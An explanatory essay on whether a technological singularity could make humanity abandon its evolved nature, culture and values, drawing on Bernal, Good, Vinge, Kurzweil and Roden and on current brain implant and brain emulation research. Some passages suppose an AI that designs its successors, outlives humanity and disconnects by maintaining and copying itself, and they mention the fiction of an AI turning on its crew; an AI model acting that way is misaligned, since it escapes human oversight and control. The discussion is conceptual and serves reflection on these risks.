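# Could a technological singularity lead humanity to abandon its heritage for something unknown?

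## What is the fear, and where does it come from?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast or so deep that people living before it cannot foresee what human life will be like afterward. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, and those who take it seriously disagree about when it would happen, how fast it would be and what part humans would play. One worry is that humanity might abandon its heritage, which is everything that people today have inherited and could pass on, including their evolved nature, culture and values.

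The fear is that people who join themselves to machines, copy their minds into computers or hand the future to artificial successors may gradually stop caring about everything their ancestors cared about. Something that nobody alive today chose or can imagine would replace those concerns, and by then nobody might want to go back.

An invented family shows how this could happen. A woman in a fishing town sings her grandmother's songs to her children, keeps the feast days and tends her parents' graves. Her daughter has a stroke at fifty and accepts an implant that restores her speech. The daughter's healthy son gets a better model at eighteen because the firms he wants to work for prefer people who have one. It does much of his reasoning, and when his mother dies he turns down his grief for a month so that he can finish a project. His children have the device from infancy, find spoken language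 slow, and have never felt a grief they could not adjust. One of them pays to run a copy of her brain on a computer. The copy makes further copies, which remove boredom, homesickness and the preference for some people over others because these take up time. Two generations later, the family's descendants do work that the town had no word for, and they never play their perfect recordings of the songs. Nobody forced any of these people, and each approved of their own step, but each judged it by values that the previous step had already changed.

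The son's implant is a case of merging, which means connecting a human mind to machines that do part of its thinking. His daughter undergoes mind uploading, also called whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. Over the whole period, the family goes through value drift, a gradual change in what a person, group or AI system ultimately cares about, which its earlier self might not have approved of. The family might reach the same end without altering anyone if it left more and more decisions to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Value lock-in is an event that permanently and greatly narrows the range of values powerful actors could hold. If it happened early in the story, it could preserve the songs, but after they were lost it could make that loss permanent.

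### From Bernal to Kurzweil

J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and committed Marxist, published a version of this story in 1929 and largely approved of it. McCray (2015), in *Worldly Devils*, says Bernal saw rational thought and radical technology as the means to confront three "enemies of the rational soul", the first of which was the world, with its limited resources and unpredictable environment.

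The second was the flesh, and in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* Bernal described replacing the body in stages. A person would first live an ordinary life for sixty to a hundred and twenty years, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons would then move the brain into a rigid cylinder, keep it alive with an artificial heart, lungs and gut, and connect its nerves to instruments such as telescopes, radio receivers and remote hands. Later, brains would connect to one another until several worked as one compound mind, whose older members could die with little loss of their memories. Synthetic parts would eventually replace brain cells. Bernal wrote that the heritage of mankind, by which he meant the biological line, would dwindle "bit by bit" until it survived, if at all, as a curious relic, and that the change might be as gradual and imperceptible as the first appearance of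 life on Earth. He thought the new life would keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit" of the old. People who fear the loss of human values do not believe the spirit would be kept.

Bernal expected that perhaps ten per cent of the population, the scientists and those who thought like them, would change themselves while the rest, at peace and well supplied, did not interfere. If the others ever noticed that something "important and terrifying" had happened, it would be too late for them to act. The changed minority might keep the Earth as a human zoo, managed so well that the people in it did not know they lived in one. Bernal saw two obstacles to such a split, science's need to recruit talent from the whole population and scientists' strong loyalty to the rest of mankind, but he thought both would weaken with time.

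Bernal gave the scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". He was guessing from the social trends of his day, and he based the guess partly on a prediction that scientific institutions would gradually become the government of a secure Soviet state, which never happened. His remarks on motive have aged better. He wrote that people change in reaching the future they want, and "becoming different we desire something new". He also expected people to alter their bodies before anyone knew how this would affect their minds.

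The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not go on as before. (Ulam does not make clear which of them used the word.) The previous sentence in the obituary, which is more relevant to heritage, describes von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, because human interests may change and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". This worry is about value drift and does not involve thinking machines.

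The part of the fear that concerns machines came from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better machines, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good held that human survival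 depended on building such a machine early, but he declined to guess what principles its successors would work on. In his account, people themselves stay as they are, and what becomes of their heritage depends on the machines' aims.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) brought human change back into the discussion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

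Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it was probably easier than AI alone because it builds on minds that already function. He had hoped to find it safer too, but ended up unsure, partly because he saw a danger in inherited human nature. Amplified individuals could form a "rather sinister elite" with competitive instincts that evolved over millions of years, whereas a mind built from nothing might be gentler.

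Even Vinge's best case troubled him. In it, humans become their own successors and live as long as they like. A mind of fixed capacity would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, so it would have to grow. Once it had grown enough, Vinge asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" The question is serious, but it does not show that the answer must be "none". Adults have outgrown the children they were, and many still love the same people. Vinge thought that much of what humans value need never be lost. His examples were knowledge, memory and thought, and did not include affection or loyalty.

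In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that microscopic robots in the bloodstream would link brains to one another and to computers, that the nonbiological portion of human intelligence would predominate in the 2030s, and that the singularity would come in 2045. He presents these changes as an extension of humanity that gives people more intelligence, longer lives and a "version 2.0" of the body. In *Reinventing humanity*, he describes people combining the knowledge, skills and quirks "that make us human" with the power of computers, though he also says that human existence will be "irreversibly altered". MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), a report of a lecture, says he still expects full merger with AI by 2045 and a millionfold expansion of intelligence.

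Kurzweil expects the machine part to predominate because, by his figures, its capacity doubles every year while that of the biological brain stays fixed. If the machine part starts with one per cent of the biological part's capacity, it overtakes the biological part within seven years and has about ten thousand times its capacity after twenty. The person has lost nothing, which is why Kurzweil can speak of extension, but the part she inherited now supplies about one ten-thousandth of the total. These figures don't show whether so small a part could still set the goals for the rest.

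### Three senses of "singularity"

These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

| Sense | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
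| Horizon of prediction | Minds beyond the human level will make a future that differs in kind from the present | Nobody can predict anything about that future without being as intelligent as those minds | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve intelligence close a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, up to physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

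Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, extending today's curves of computing progress to 2099 assumes that the years after superhuman AI are predictable and that progress will not suddenly leave the curve. The first assumption contradicts the strong horizon claim, and the second contradicts the strong explosion claim.

The fear for human heritage depends on something like the core claim about the horizon, that minds will appear that differ in kind from present ones and that people today cannot say what those minds will want. This is where the "something unknown" comes from. The fear does not require any of the strong claims, and the strong version of the horizon claim would weaken it. If nothing about the values of such minds is predictable, then no one can predict that they will be indifferent to human values.

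Acceleration and an intelligence explosion mainly affect how much time people have to notice what is happening and change course. Bernal's scheme had neither a smooth curve of acceleration nor a self-improving machine, and a drift lasting five hundred years could erase a heritage as completely as one lasting five. Even an intelligence explosion could be faster or slower. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays and will probably be the first that AI takes over. The chip-production loop has the longest delays because it requires building factories.

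### What would have to happen

Human extinction and a hostile takeover by AI are different fears, and people often run them together with this one. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* traces the popular image of dangerous AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and sets it beside Kurzweil's idea of a merger. A takeover has an opponent, and most people would resist if they could. The loss of a heritage may be gradual and peaceful, and the people concerned may want every step of it. (They need not want it: the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described evolutionary scenarios in which competition removes human values against everyone's wishes.)

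The feared outcome is different from extinction, and either could happen without the other. The inhabitants of Bernal's zoo are alive and human, but the future belongs to others. The last biological human might also die while uploaded minds kept up human songs and feasts. Vinge thought that physical extinction might not be "the scariest possibility". He imagined minds of human ability working as components inside larger ones, some with a single-minded dedication that would count today as mental illness. He suggested that these might be the nearest thing to humans left.

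For the fear to come true, four things must all be true. First, at least one of the technologies has to work, whether that is implants that share in thinking, mind uploads, or AGI that can manage without people. Second, its use has to be wide, though Bernal's ten per cent suggests that a minority might be enough if that minority shapes what comes later.

The third link is that values change greatly as a result. Values change anyway, and Bernal doubted that an educated Athenian would have thought modern civilisation a worthy outcome of his efforts. The claim therefore has to be that the technology causes a much larger change in values than usually occurs between generations.

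The last link is that nobody reverses the change. Lock-in could prevent a reversal. So could what the philosopher David Roden calls disconnection, when something made by or descended from humans becomes able to live and reproduce outside the human social and technical network.

The chance of the whole chain is the chance of the first link multiplied by the chance of each later link given the ones before it. If each of the four links had a seven in ten chance, the chance of the whole chain would be about one in four. These figures are only an illustration, and each link should be examined separately before they are all given equal odds. The fourth in particular depends on the third, because the people able to undo the change would judge it by the values it had given them.

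## What would count as abandoning the human heritage?

Human heritage has three parts: evolved nature, culture and values. Evolved nature is what people inherit through their genes, such as a body that needs sleep and a mind that recognises faces. Culture is what they learn from one another, such as a language, a recipe or a way of burying the dead. Values are what they care about for its own sake. People can lose any one and keep the other two, so "abandoning the heritage" could mean several different things.

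People lose their culture more often than their evolved nature or their values. The grandchildren of emigrants may not speak the old language or cook the old food, but they have the same kind of bodies and brains as their grandparents, and they may love their children and honour their dead just as much. Losing evolved nature alone would be stranger. If everyone in the fishing town of the earlier example became an upload and still sang on the feast days out of love for the songs, they would lose their bodies but keep most of the rest of their heritage. Values can also disappear while nature and culture stay. Suppose that two centuries later the town's inhabitants are biologically unaltered and still perform every rite correctly, but they do it for tourists and would stop if the tourists stopped paying.

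A change in one layer tends to cause changes in the others. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) gives two examples from prehistory. Dairy farming favoured genes that let adults digest milk, so a cultural practice altered human bodies. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon proposes that early use of symbols likewise favoured brains that were good at learning language. Both changes were accidental and slow. A culture that can edit brains on purpose could change them much faster, and the values that depend on people's brains might change too.

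### Brown's human universals

The anthropologist Donald Brown tried to list what all peoples have in common. *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (Brown, 2004) counts something as universal if, as far as anyone has checked, it occurs in every people that historians and ethnographers have described. The list in *Human Universals* (Brown, 2002) includes music, dance, jokes, gossip, gift giving, hospitality, promises, mourning, fear of death and a preference for one's own children and close kin. It also includes envy, revenge, rape and ethnocentrism.

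The list mixes evolved nature with culture. In *Human Universals (1991)*, a look back at his book, Brown (2017) says some entries are strictly cultural, such as cooking with fire, while many others suggest a rich human nature. In *Human universals and their implications*, Brown (2000) traces some universals to ancient customs that spread everywhere or to experiences that every environment provides, and others to the evolved mind. The difference matters because people could give up cooking without changing anyone's brain, whereas ridding small children of their fear of strangers would probably require changing their brains.

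Individual entries on Brown's list of universals are open to dispute. Brown says he would now reconsider the Oedipus complex. He also says that researchers have revised the claims about colour words and that many field studies leave out the details needed to check a given universal. Cultural anthropologists remain less persuaded than psychologists. But the list is long enough to lose a few entries and still show that people share a great deal.

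The list has two faults as a test of abandonment. It contains only what every people has, so a future society could keep "music" and "death rituals" while losing every song and prayer that now exists. It also contains things that most people would gladly lose, such as rape and revenge, so a society that ended them would count as having departed from the human pattern.

The list also doesn't help much in judging the family's first steps. Dependence on tools and techniques for altering mood or consciousness are both universals. When the son turned down his grief for a month, he used one universal practice, altering mood, to lessen another, mourning, and the list doesn't show which matters more.

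### Roden's disconnection thesis

David Roden avoids the need for a list. He starts from what he calls speculative posthumanism, the claim that technical change could lead descendants of present humans to stop being human. The claim does not imply that this change is likely or good. Speculative posthumanism also differs from critical posthumanism, a school in the humanities. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, explains that this school criticises humanism and its question of what it means to be human, and does not focus on a future successor to humans.

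Roden writes of "alteration" where many others write of "enhancement". Nick Bostrom, for example, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. Roden thinks this definition leaves out paths on which people lose one capacity as they gain another. Groups of people who shared a rich, wordless medium of thought might stop needing language, and then lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express. He also mentions the Borg of *Star Trek*, who are formidable as a collective although each member has lost the power to reflect and choose.

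Speculative posthumanism is a weaker claim than what Roden calls the singularity hypothesis, which holds that an intelligence explosion would produce posthuman minds. Speculative posthumanism requires only that posthumans could arise in some way. The singularity hypothesis therefore implies it, but someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible can still accept it. Roden adds that natural selection has already produced new forms of life, including humans, and that nothing about the present suggests such novelty has ended. This makes the possibility of posthumans hard to deny, but it gives little indication of when they might appear, because natural selection usually works over far longer periods than anyone plans for.

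Narrow descent is through sexual reproduction, while Roden's wide descent also includes clones, uploads, synthetic organisms and AI systems. All wide descendants come from the "Wide Human", his name for the worldwide network of people and the animals, tools, languages, laws and cities they live by. Something belongs to this network if it depends on the network for its continued functioning and contributes to the network's operation to some degree. Cows, mobile phones and toothbrushes are therefore widely human. Members of *Homo sapiens* are both widely and narrowly human.

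Roden counts even a toothbrush as human in a sense because people and the rest of the network depend on each other. Many abilities that people think of as their own depend on the network. For example, people can divide large numbers because others taught them a system of numerals and a method. Cities and financial markets, in turn, would stop working without people.

Roden then defines wide descent recursively, which means that the definition applies to its own results:

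1. If part of the Wide Human causes a technically mediated process, whatever results from that process is a wide human descendant.
2. If a wide human descendant causes such a process, whatever results is also a wide human descendant.

Suppose engineers build an AI system, that system designs a second, and the second designs a third. All three are wide human descendants, although no person worked on the third.

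No wide human descendant is posthuman yet. One becomes posthuman when technical alteration causes it to leave the Wide Human network, and all its own wide descendants then count as posthuman too. This departure, called disconnection, requires the ability to function and reproduce without the network. A farm pig that escapes and breeds in the woods does not qualify, because no technical change gave it that ability. Present AI systems do not qualify either, because people build and repair the machines they run on. Roden (2018) restates the idea in terms of independent agents in *Disconnection at the Limit*, where a robot remains widely human as long as its existence depends on the functions it performs for humans.

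### Human essence and reproductive isolation

A more familiar approach would be to define humans by an essence, a set of properties that no human can lack. If the ability to deliberate and choose were one of these properties, anyone who lost it would cease to be human, and people could judge a technology by which essential properties it removed. Roden grants that this method would be convenient but rejects it because, in his view, essences play no part in the best scientific explanations of how living things and societies arose. Natural selection works on differences between particular organisms. On this view, a species is a single large thing with a history, which can split as a river can, and its members need not all match one template. Roden thinks of the Wide Human in the same way, so he treats disconnection as a split that does not depend on losing any particular property.

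The argument is stronger in biology than in ethics. Biologists may have no use for a human essence while people still have good reason to ask which features make a life recognisably human. Roden allows for this, saying that his thesis makes essences unnecessary but does not itself rule them out.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar also avoids appealing to essences but distinguishes humans from posthumans differently. In *Thoughts about our species' future*, Agar (2010) argues against radical enhancement, which raises human attributes and abilities far above what is currently possible. According to Roden, Agar holds that posthumans would arise only if radical enhancement created reproductive barriers between the enhanced and everyone else. This criterion follows the biologist Ernst Mayr, who distinguished species by whether their members can breed with one another.

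Reproductive isolation is easier to check than an essence, but it gives odd results. If an engineered chromosome prevented a group from having children with outsiders, the group would count as a separate species even if its looks, songs and affections were unchanged. A woman whose implants did nearly all her thinking would still count as human as long as she could have a child with an unenhanced man. Roden objects that breeding barriers will matter less if laboratories routinely move genes between species. He also points out that Mayr's concept does not apply to beings that do not reproduce sexually, which would include uploads and AI systems.

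Agar cares about the boundary between species because he thinks values may differ across it. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post on his book *Humanity's End*, replies that he must therefore show that people who cross the boundary lose something important. Agar offers a better reason for concern in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*. He writes that many of the experiences that matter most to people depend on human-level capacities. People care about Jane Austen's fiction for what they learn from it about human beings, and they care about distinctively human ways of relating to those closest to them. This argument is about values, so a reader who outgrew Austen would lose the same thing whether or not she could still have children with ordinary humans.

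### Two meanings of "unknown"

Vinge thought that what follows a singularity is unknown because people could not understand it. The closest comparison he could find was the rise of humankind. A chimpanzee could not have predicted the stock exchange and would not understand one if it saw it.

Roden means that nobody can predict a disconnection before it happens, although people may understand it afterwards. He calls this diachronic emergence, which means that people can learn the result of a process only by letting it run, not by inferring it from the starting state. His main reason is that only a working prototype reliably shows that a new technology is feasible. Until one exists, nobody can say which technologies could cause a disconnection. He compares this to the work of nineteenth-century logicians such as Boole and Frege, which later shaped programming languages in ways nobody at the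 time could have forecast. The comparison is persuasive about distant effects but less so about a technology that is nearly finished, and Roden allows that people might recognise the danger at that stage.

Roden also denies that posthumans would be incomprehensible to humans in principle. That would require human thought to have a fixed limit, which is the kind of essence he rejects. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens able to think in both human and posthuman ways. His earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, says that posthumans would be interpretable in principle but "not necessarily by us".

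That qualification removes much of the reassurance. If only an altered person can understand posthumans, the judgment of anyone who could report whether posthumans kept the things that matter may itself have changed. On Vinge's account, unaltered people could never find out whether the heritage had survived, whereas on Roden's they might, but only once the change was under way. This difficulty underlies the ethical bind Roden calls the "posthuman impasse".

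### What disconnection leaves out

Disconnection concerns independence, not values. In his earlier abstract, Roden used the word for something closer to the fear of losing human heritage. Posthuman lives might have values humans could not compare with their own, or might be impossible for humans to understand. He removed both conditions in the full paper. The new definition covers more cases, but it no longer captures what most people fear losing.

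Disconnection is neither necessary nor sufficient for abandoning the human heritage. A colony of uploads on a ship that repairs itself and builds other ships would be disconnected, because it would need nothing from Earth. But if the uploads kept the town's feast days because they loved them, much of the heritage would still be alive among them. Unaltered people in a city who had stopped caring about everything their great-grandparents cared about would have lost their heritage, even though they were still part of the Wide Human. Disconnection mainly affects whether anyone could reverse a loss, since a group that needs nothing from other people has little reason to listen to them.

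Two further tests deal with values directly. The first is continuity of values, meaning whether later people still care, for its own sake, about a large part of what earlier people cared about. This test has to compare the beginning of the process with the end, because small losses add up. If each generation keeps nine tenths of the original concerns that reached it, about a third remain after ten generations (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35) and about a tenth after twenty-two. No parent in that sequence would notice much difference in their children. Only the loss beyond what ordinary history produces counts toward abandonment.

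The other test is reflective endorsement, which means that the person being changed approves of the change with full information and before it has altered their judgment. The approvals in the invented family fail this test because nobody knew where the steps were leading, and the woman who sang the songs had no say in what came after her.

Full information is the hardest condition to meet. If Roden is right, nobody can have it before the first disconnection, and if Vinge is right, nobody could understand it. For the most radical changes, people would have to rely on less, such as the testimony of earlier volunteers or a trial they could undo.

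A change can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A man who understands exactly what he is doing might have a doctor remove his envy, which is on Brown's list. His values would change with his approval, and few people would accuse him of abandoning his heritage. A government could also keep everyone's values constant by force, without anyone's approval. The loss that people fear fails both tests. It is a large break in values that those who began the process would have rejected had they known where it led.

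### Three cases

| Criterion | Person with a memory implant | Uploaded mind that has delegated most of its thinking | AI trained on human writing that outlives humanity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human universals | All can remain | Many bodily ones gone; language and jokes may remain | Descriptions of them survive; the practices may not |
| Reproductive isolation | Still human | Does not apply, or no longer human | Does not apply |
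| Disconnection | Still in the network | Still in the network while it depends on people | Disconnected if it can maintain and reproduce itself |
| Continuity of values | Probably intact | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Reflective endorsement | Possible | Possible for the upload, doubtful for the delegation | Possible only for the people who build it |

A young teacher with a brain injury might receive an implant that stores names and conversations. She can have children with anyone she could before, and she depends on the human network more than she used to, because she now needs a manufacturer. Her doctors can tell her in advance most of what she would want to know. By every criterion, she has abandoned nothing. But if the device also fades distressing memories, she might no longer miss her dead brother after three years. Her fertility and her place in the network would be unchanged, so only the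 two tests about values would detect the difference, not Agar's or Roden's criteria.

The uploaded mind is harder to classify. Whether it is the same person as the man whose brain was scanned is a separate question, about personal identity. It does not eat, sleep or give birth, so a good part of Brown's list no longer describes it. If Agar's criterion applies at all, the upload is on the far side of a reproductive barrier. By Roden's criterion it remains widely human for as long as people maintain its computers and it does some work for them. (If it did no work at all, his 2013 definition would exclude it from the Wide Human even though it could not survive a power cut. His later emphasis on independence avoids this result.)

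The upload's values are difficult to establish because it has handed most of its thinking to other systems. If asked about its daughter, it may give the same warm answer the man would have given, even though the systems that run its affairs have not contacted her for years. Any assessment of continuity of values must therefore consider what the upload and its systems do as well as what it says. Endorsement is also uncertain. The man may have understood what he was agreeing to when he consented to the scan, but the upload probably approved each later delegation on the advice of systems it had already delegated to.

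The AI system keeps running after everyone who wrote its training texts has died. It counts as a wide human descendant because people made it, and it is a clear case of disconnection if it can run power stations, make chips and build copies of itself. Evolved nature is entirely gone. Culture may survive better here than in the other cases, since the system could store every recorded song and recipe. Human values may not survive, because a system can describe in detail what people loved without caring about any of it.

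Nobody undergoes a change in this case, so the nearest equivalent to endorsement is whether the people who built the system understood that it might succeed them and approved. If an unrelated plague killed them, humanity would have lost its heritage without abandoning it. By Roden's criterion, the system is the sharpest break of the three, yet it might be the only thing left that could reproduce the grandmother's songs, and the criterion doesn't determine whether it ever would.

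## Can human minds be joined to machines, and do people want that?

Merging and uploading threaten the human heritage only if the technology works and many people use it. Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of any animal's brain, even a worm's. Brain implants let a small number of paralysed people speak, type and control a computer, but they only read instructions from the brain and add nothing to a person's thinking. Their users want to regain a lost ability, although some of the companies involved intend the technology for everyone.

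### How a speech implant works

When a person speaks, cells in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, send signals to the muscles of the mouth, tongue and larynx. In people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, the signals no longer arrive, but the motor cortex still produces them. A brain-computer interface records these signals with electrodes, and a program called a decoder works out which words or movements the person is attempting.

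The longest home trial of a speech implant involved one man. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man with ALS who was 45 when he joined the trial, could not use his limbs and could barely make himself understood. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Wires run from them through his skin to a set of computers on a cart. The system then works as follows:

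1. Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second. Software counts the sharp dips that nearby nerve cells produce when they fire, and measures the strength of the signal.
2. Every 20 milliseconds the software condenses these readings into 512 numbers, two for each electrode.
3. A neural network, trained on his earlier sentences, uses the numbers to estimate which of the 39 basic sounds of American English he is attempting.
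4. A language model turns the estimates into the likeliest sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. A synthesiser can then read the sentence aloud in a copy of the voice he had before his illness.

The software supplies a little of the wording. When the brain signals are ambiguous, the language model chooses words based on what people usually say in English, much as a phone completes a word. The man can correct the result by looking at buttons on the screen.

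In nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, spoke 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. His earlier methods, a head-controlled mouse and people trained to interpret him, gave him six or seven words a minute. When researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen and he tried to voice them, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of the words right at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, which tired him less, he managed about 50 words a minute at 96.5 per cent accuracy. The decoder did less well in ordinary conversation. By his own strict ratings, it got 53 per cent of sentences entirely right at the first attempt and another 26 per cent mostly right, and he corrected 13 per cent himself. Card and colleagues do not know how well the results would carry over to other patients.

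Another implant lets people type by attempting to move their fingers. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the faster of two participants reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, he learned to type faster with practice, going from 30 to 40 characters a minute to 110, while the design of the decoder stayed the same.

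Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, had 21 participants by January 2026. Company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) include typing at up to 40 words a minute and moving a cursor as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse. No health regulator has approved the device. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute in its speech trial, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). But in March 2026 the system still took a few seconds to turn brain signals into speech and made mistakes, Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !* reported.

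### From reading speech to adding to thought

*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts natural conversation at about 160 words a minute, so the man with ALS speaks at roughly a third of the normal rate. That is a large gain for someone who had almost lost his speech, but a healthy person would gain nothing from it, and even a perfect speech implant would do no more for them than a microphone does.

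An implant that offered healthy people something new would have to read thoughts they had not tried to speak, or put information into the brain. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested the first of these in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. They recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people and found that silently imagined words produce much the same pattern of activity as attempted speech, only weaker. Three of the participants imagined sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, and the decoder got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. Two of them also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the error rate rose to between 26 and 54 per cent.

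Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers that the decoder found in their brain activity tended to rise as the count went on. When people thought freely, for instance about a favourite quotation from a film, the output was mostly gibberish. The electrodes pick up words that a person is silently saying, with many errors, and so far they yield little of whatever else goes on in a mind. (Kunz and colleagues also trained a decoder to ignore inner speech, and built another that stays locked until its user thinks of a keyword.)

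Sending information into the brain is less advanced than reading it out. Speech implants give the user no signal back, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of the field. Other devices do stimulate the nervous system. Deep brain stimulation eases the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, and some experimental prostheses return a sense of touch or pressure, as *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes. Neither comes close to supplying a memory or a line of reasoning. Engineers would have to know which cells to stimulate, and in what pattern, to produce a particular thought in a particular person.

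The closest thing to a merger with AI is a prototype that Neuralink tried with one participant. He can use his implant to give orders to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on his computer, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). Neuralink has published no figures on the prototype's speed or reliability. Grok would do the same work for someone who typed the orders, and the man reads the results with his eyes. Healthy people hand tasks to AI agents every day without surgery, so merging in this loose sense needs no breakthrough in neuroscience. No laboratory has an implant like the one in the invented family, which does a young man's reasoning inside his own head.

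### What it would take to upload a mind

Uploading needs a far more complete record of the brain than any implant provides. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal processes behind a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that there was none.

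The scan destroys the brain, so the procedure starts with preserving it. One method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, fixes the tissue with chemicals and then stores it at very low temperature. This stops all electrical activity, so a memory can survive only if it is stored in the brain's structure. *Structural brain preservation* gives reasons to think that long-term memories are. In some operations, surgeons cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. Some avalanche victims have recovered in the same way after the cold stopped their hearts. Whatever a person was thinking just before preservation would probably be lost.

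Technicians would then cut the brain into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data for one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The best compression methods shrink such data by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave about 16 to 22 million terabytes. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts. Expansion microscopy, a newer technique, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it can also label some of those molecules.

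Next, software traces every nerve cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the brain. To simulate a working brain from this diagram, programmers would also need to know how each cell responds to its inputs and how its connections change as the person learns. Recordings from living brains provide some of this information, but no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the nerve cells in any animal at once.

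| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded cell by cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete nervous systems | About half of the nervous system |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brains, male and female | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1 per cent |
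| Human | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, with 104 cells fully checked | Tiny regions, in patients only |

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single advanced graphics processor is already fast enough to do the arithmetic for a simplified mouse brain, but has less than a third of the memory required. Researchers have also simulated networks of simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain, but they could not have used a real person's wiring because nobody has mapped it.

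The worm C. elegans is the best evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986, but forty years later, models based on that connectome can reproduce only some of the worm's simple behaviours. Models of the fruit fly brain have correctly predicted which circuits control feeding and grooming, but these are instincts shared by the whole species, and an upload would have to keep what one individual had learned. Zanichelli and colleagues say researchers still do not know which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

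### What neuroscientists expect

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in autumn 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had presented work at a conference on computational neuroscience. About 71 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of those connections. The respondents did not agree on how fine a scan would have to be to read a memory.

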